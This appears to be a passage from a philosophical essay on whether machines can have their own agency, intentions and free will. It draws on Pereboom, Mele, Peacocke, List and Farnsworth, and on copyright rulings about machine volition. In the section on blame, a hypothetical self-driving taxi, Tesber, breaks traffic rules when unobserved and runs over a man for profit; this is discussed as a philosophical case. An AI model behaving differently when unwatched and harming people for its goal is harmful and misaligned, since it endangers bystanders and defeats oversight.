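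This answers Lovelace only if she wanted machines to surprise their makers. She may instead have wanted their actions to originate in the machines themselves. Dice surprise the person who throws them, but they don't originate anything. A choice can also originate in someone without surprising anybody. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says his friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because he dislikes it, yet the choice is still up to him. His example counts against *Free will as structured unpredictability*, which defines free will as a capacity for choice beyond deterministic prediction. Machines surprise people easily in any case. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, point out that programmers often don't foresee how their own programs will behave after learning.

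In another reply, which Berkich quotes, Turing suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. The rules it acquired would change as it learned, under fixed rules that he compared to the US Constitution. Much of what the machine did would come from its education rather than its original program. But its teachers would choose the lessons and rewards, so Lovelace could still say that its purposes started with the teachers.

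### Agency on loan

Berkich sets out a sceptical view on which machines have only derived agency, much as words on a page have only derived intentionality. In outline:

1. A machine's purposes come entirely from its design specification.
2. If someone else's specification fixes a thing's purposes, whatever it does only extends that person's agency.
3. Therefore whatever a machine does only extends its designer's agency.

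On this view, the Mars rovers acted for themselves no more than a litter-picker does when someone uses it to reach a can.

Berkich disputes the first premise. Engineers can "evolve" a program by copying many candidates with random changes, discarding those that do badly and copying the rest again. They may end up with a working program they don't understand, which Berkich says nobody, strictly speaking, programmed. Some programs also write other programs, partly from information that their sensors collect. These examples show that designers needn't decide everything a machine does, but not that its main purpose is its own, because somebody chose the test that determined which programs were kept.

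The second premise is weaker, because people also get purposes from others. The Hungarian educator László Polgár planned to raise exceptional children before he had any, and he trained his three daughters in chess from an early age. One of them, Judit, became the strongest female player in history. Her games were her own achievements, though her father had planned her career.

Immanuel Kant worried that people might be no freer than machines. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* explains that he thought being moved by our own ideas was not enough for freedom. If we had nothing more, we would be like a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. Polgár only influenced his daughters, so a sceptic may want to compare the machine with a person whose character someone else designed completely.

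### Professor Plum and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom provides such a comparison in four cases. In each of them, Professor Plum kills a man called White for his own advantage. He thinks it over, acts in character and could have responded to some reasons not to do it. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning differs:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason selfishly just before he decides.
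2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
4. He is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

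Alfred Mele gives an example without neuroscientists, in which a goddess, Diana, assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom in a deterministic world. She has calculated that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do something she wants done. Ernie grows up normally, thinks clearly and has excellent self-control, and he does what Diana planned. He would have lived the same life if the same egg had formed in the usual way. It is hard to see why Diana's plan should make him less free.

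Michael McKenna reasons through Pereboom's series in reverse. If an ordinary Plum can be responsible in a deterministic world, and no difference between neighbouring cases matters, then the manipulated Plum can be responsible too. The cases alone don't settle whether to start from the ordinary Plum or the manipulated one. But anyone who excuses a robot simply because engineers planned its character should also excuse Ernie, and must then explain why the rest of us are different.

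In these cases, Pereboom assumes that Plum intends to kill White and asks whether he is responsible. So even if Pereboom is right, he hasn't shown that someone whose character others arranged lacks intentions. If a machine meets the other conditions for intending, its designers' plans may excuse it from blame, but it still has the intention.

### When another person carries out the intention

Christopher Peacocke imagined someone who interferes after the intention has formed. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain, then deliberately stimulates the nerves to his muscles to produce the intended movement. The patient's intention caused the movement, but Peacocke denies that the patient made it intentionally, because an agent must originate his own actions.

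*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* treats this as a problem for causal theories of action such as Davidson's. Philosophers call a causal route of the wrong kind, like the one that took Smith to England, a deviant causal chain. One remedy requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. Peacocke's case meets this condition, because if the patient had intended to raise his other arm, the neurophysiologist would have raised that one.

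Peacocke therefore stipulates that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. John Bishop challenges this rule with a case in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant acts intentionally, but the patient still seems to move his own body. Bishop distinguishes the two cases by where information about the movement goes. It returns to the patient's brain when the assistant holds the wires, but in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist, if anyone. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that Peacocke's case would be no less deviant if the neurophysiologist also passed this information on to the patient.

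There is still no agreed rule, but the examples help with machines. Suppose the language-model agent looking for a room in Leeds can't send emails itself. If a clerk reads each draft and decides whether to send it, she resembles the neurophysiologist. If she forwards every draft unread, she is more like the assistant. The engineer who designed the agent is in neither position, because she made her decisions before the agent had a plan, so they don't come between the plan and the emails.

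People often cause one another's actions in that earlier way. Myles Brand, whom the same paper quotes, says that someone can be commanded, coerced or even hypnotised into acting, but the action is still his. Peacocke's case therefore supports the claim that a remote operator can take over a robot's agency, but it doesn't show that an engineer has done so just by building the robot.

### Upbringing, evolution, training and design

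A sceptic who defends the argument for derived agency has to find a relevant difference between how machines and people get their purposes. One candidate is foresight, since engineers have particular goals in mind and natural selection has none. But Diana also had a particular act in mind, as some parents do. Trainers also sometimes fail to produce the goal they want, as with the CoinRun program that ignored the coin. If foresight prevents a goal from being a machine's own, this program owns its goal only because its training went wrong.

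*The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* suggests another difference between training a machine and raising a child. On its account, we "make" a robot carer a certain way when we cause it to be that way without persuasion or something similar. When a language model fails in training, engineers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than try to persuade it to do better. Parents can give a child reasons, which she can sometimes reject. This difference is real, but parents don't persuade a baby to have a certain temperament or to learn her first language. And a user can change what a trained model does by giving it an argument, without changing its weights.

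Mele suggests looking at whether someone bypassed a person's ability to control her own values. In one of his examples, brainwashers give Beth, an easygoing philosopher, the same values as her hard-working colleague Ann. Ann developed those values over time, while Beth had no say in the change. Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's account to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They argue that even a robot with every capacity usually required of a moral agent would lack autonomy because engineers produced it. They later add that robots cannot shed the attitudes their engineers gave them, a passage Altehenger, Menges and Schulte quote in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024).

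A new robot is unlike Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to overwrite. Her case is more like a company retraining a model that already had settled aims, if any model has them. The objection that a robot can't shed its attitudes is better, but it concerns what the robot can do now, not its origin. Engineers might build a robot that could examine its goals and give some of them up. It would have to judge them by other goals or standards that came from its makers, but people also judge some of their values by other values they grew up with.

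Continuing control seems to matter too. A company can change its model's aims overnight, whereas parents gradually lose power over their child's. The neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case have similar power over Plum, whose decision seems least his own in that case. If a machine could revise its goals and nobody else controlled them, the fact that people designed it would be a poor reason to deny that its intentions were its own.

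### List's three conditions

List doesn't require an agent to control everything that shaped its character, because no human could meet that standard. He says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
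3. Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List explains the third condition with a vote in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" controls his arm if he wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too detailed to meet this test, because if one nerve cell had fired slightly later, he would probably have had the same intention and raised his arm anyway. List asks whether a machine's goals and representations sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level states do.

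A machine that runs a deterministic program seems unable to meet the second condition. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the rebuilt cleaning robot goes to its dock when the battery is at 19.2 per cent and to its charging mat at 19.6 per cent. Given the exact reading and the state of every circuit, it can do only one thing. But if we specify only that its battery is low and it wants to charge, it could do either. List thinks the second kind of possibility is what matters for choice.

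If we describe a roulette ball only roughly, it could also land in any of several pockets, yet it doesn't choose where to land. List can exclude the ball because it has no beliefs or goals, but he still has to explain why leaving out details gives the robot a real option. He answers that when we explain an action by an agent's goals, we already assume that the agent had a choice. That is a reason to talk of options, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a real option requires more than one physically possible future.

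List started from Dennett's work but disagrees with him about Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought Luther chose freely even though he could not have done otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. List also rejects Dennett's view that a system is an agent by definition if treating it as one yields enough useful predictions. He thinks such predictions are only evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

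List does not credit a thermostat, a chess computer or an ordinary cleaning robot with free will, since we can explain what they do at least as simply without mentioning choices. A system might qualify if it were so complex that explaining it without mentioning choices was impractical. But what is practical depends on who is explaining. If scientists found a simpler explanation of a machine next year, the machine would not have changed. List can say that only our evidence would have changed, but he would then need to explain what it is evidence of.

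All three conditions concern how a system works now, so Plum and Ernie could meet them, and so could a machine whose main goal came from its engineers. List's account therefore doesn't support the idea that design alone rules out free will, but it includes no criterion for when a goal is an agent's own.

### From game-playing agents to living things

List presents a framework and doesn't claim that any current system has free will. In 2025, Frank Martela used the same three conditions to argue that agents built on large language models already have what he calls functional free will. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but would drop the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser kind of free will. One of Martela's examples is Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the computer game Minecraft. Voyager proposes many of its own tasks, writes short programs to carry them out and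 saves the programs that work, but its designers wrote the instruction to discover as many different things as possible.

*Can A Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion about the robots of its day. Farnsworth agrees that a free agent must have more than one option and an internal way of choosing that isn't merely random. He also requires a self that determines the choice, which only a "Kantian whole" can have. This is a system whose parts produce and maintain one another, as the organs of an animal do. In his view, robots fail mainly because they are not Kantian wholes. He thinks consciousness is probably unnecessary, and that fairly simple organisms may qualify if they can learn.

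An engineer might be able to give a machine the missing ability to produce parts of itself. Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* describes a solar-powered robot that maintains itself by installing replacement parts. It depends on deliveries, much as people depend on vitamins their bodies can't make. Schwitzgebel suggests that the robot could assemble a new leg from separately delivered components, and would then be producing part of itself in a minimal sense.

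Even if this robot is a Kantian whole, that doesn't settle who owns its goals. Ernie is a living organism whose parts maintain one another, yet Diana planned what he would do. Farnsworth may have found a condition for having a self, but a self can have goals that somebody else arranged.

### The taxi that doesn't stop

These questions affect whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Altehenger and colleagues imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. In a narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit. It has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching, and in the same situation it also runs the man over.

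They argue that Tesber is blameworthy in the sense that we can rightly call it ruthless and disapprove of what it did. This doesn't imply that it deserves punishment. On the account they adopt, an agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains the act. They also discuss a learning-based theory of desire, on which Tesber wants profit for its own sake if representing a profit strengthens whatever processes led to it.

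Tesber also lacks a desire not to kill people, but a missing desire doesn't always explain an act. We can say that crops failed because the rain didn't come, since rain could easily have come, but not that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and that it would then have stopped. A toddler or a dog couldn't easily have had that desire, so they don't blame toddlers or dogs in the same way.

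The engineers' power over Tesber's desires therefore helps to make Tesber blameworthy, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä treat the same power as an excuse. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him so. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it wouldn't change what he is like. This is convincing about Travis, but someone who thinks that desires require feelings will say that Tesber is dangerous but not ruthless. Even if we blame Tesber, we can also blame the company that gave it profit as its only goal.

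### Volition in copyright law

American courts have had to decide whether machines act volitionally. *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) discusses a rule that a company is directly liable for an illegal copy only if it made the copy volitionally. In *Netcom*, a user posted copyrighted Church of Scientology texts online, and an internet provider's servers copied them automatically. The court found that the provider lacked the necessary volition.

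In 2008 another court heard a case about a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on its equipment. It said an employee who makes a copy on request acts volitionally, but a machine "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". Courts are much stricter with people. The singer Michael Bolton was liable for copying an Isley Brothers song even though he did so subconsciously.

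Chatterjee and Fromer imagine replacing every internet server with a person who copies and passes on whatever arrives. The system would work as before, but the courts' reasoning implies it would now have volition at every point. They argue that copyright law may need only functional volition, because its main purpose is to give authors an incentive to create. A machine might have enough if it could identify material that was likely to be protected and avoid copying it. An ordinary photocopier can't do this, but a more sophisticated program could. Judging fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, would be much harder. They leave open whether criminal law should require consciousness, since part of its purpose is to punish.

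The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Chatterjee and Fromer suggest this may need to change. If a company's program had functional volition, they would treat it as the company's agent, much like an employee, and hold the company directly liable for the copies it made. An employer can be liable for an act that is the employee's own, so a court could hold a machine's owner liable without denying that the machine had a will.
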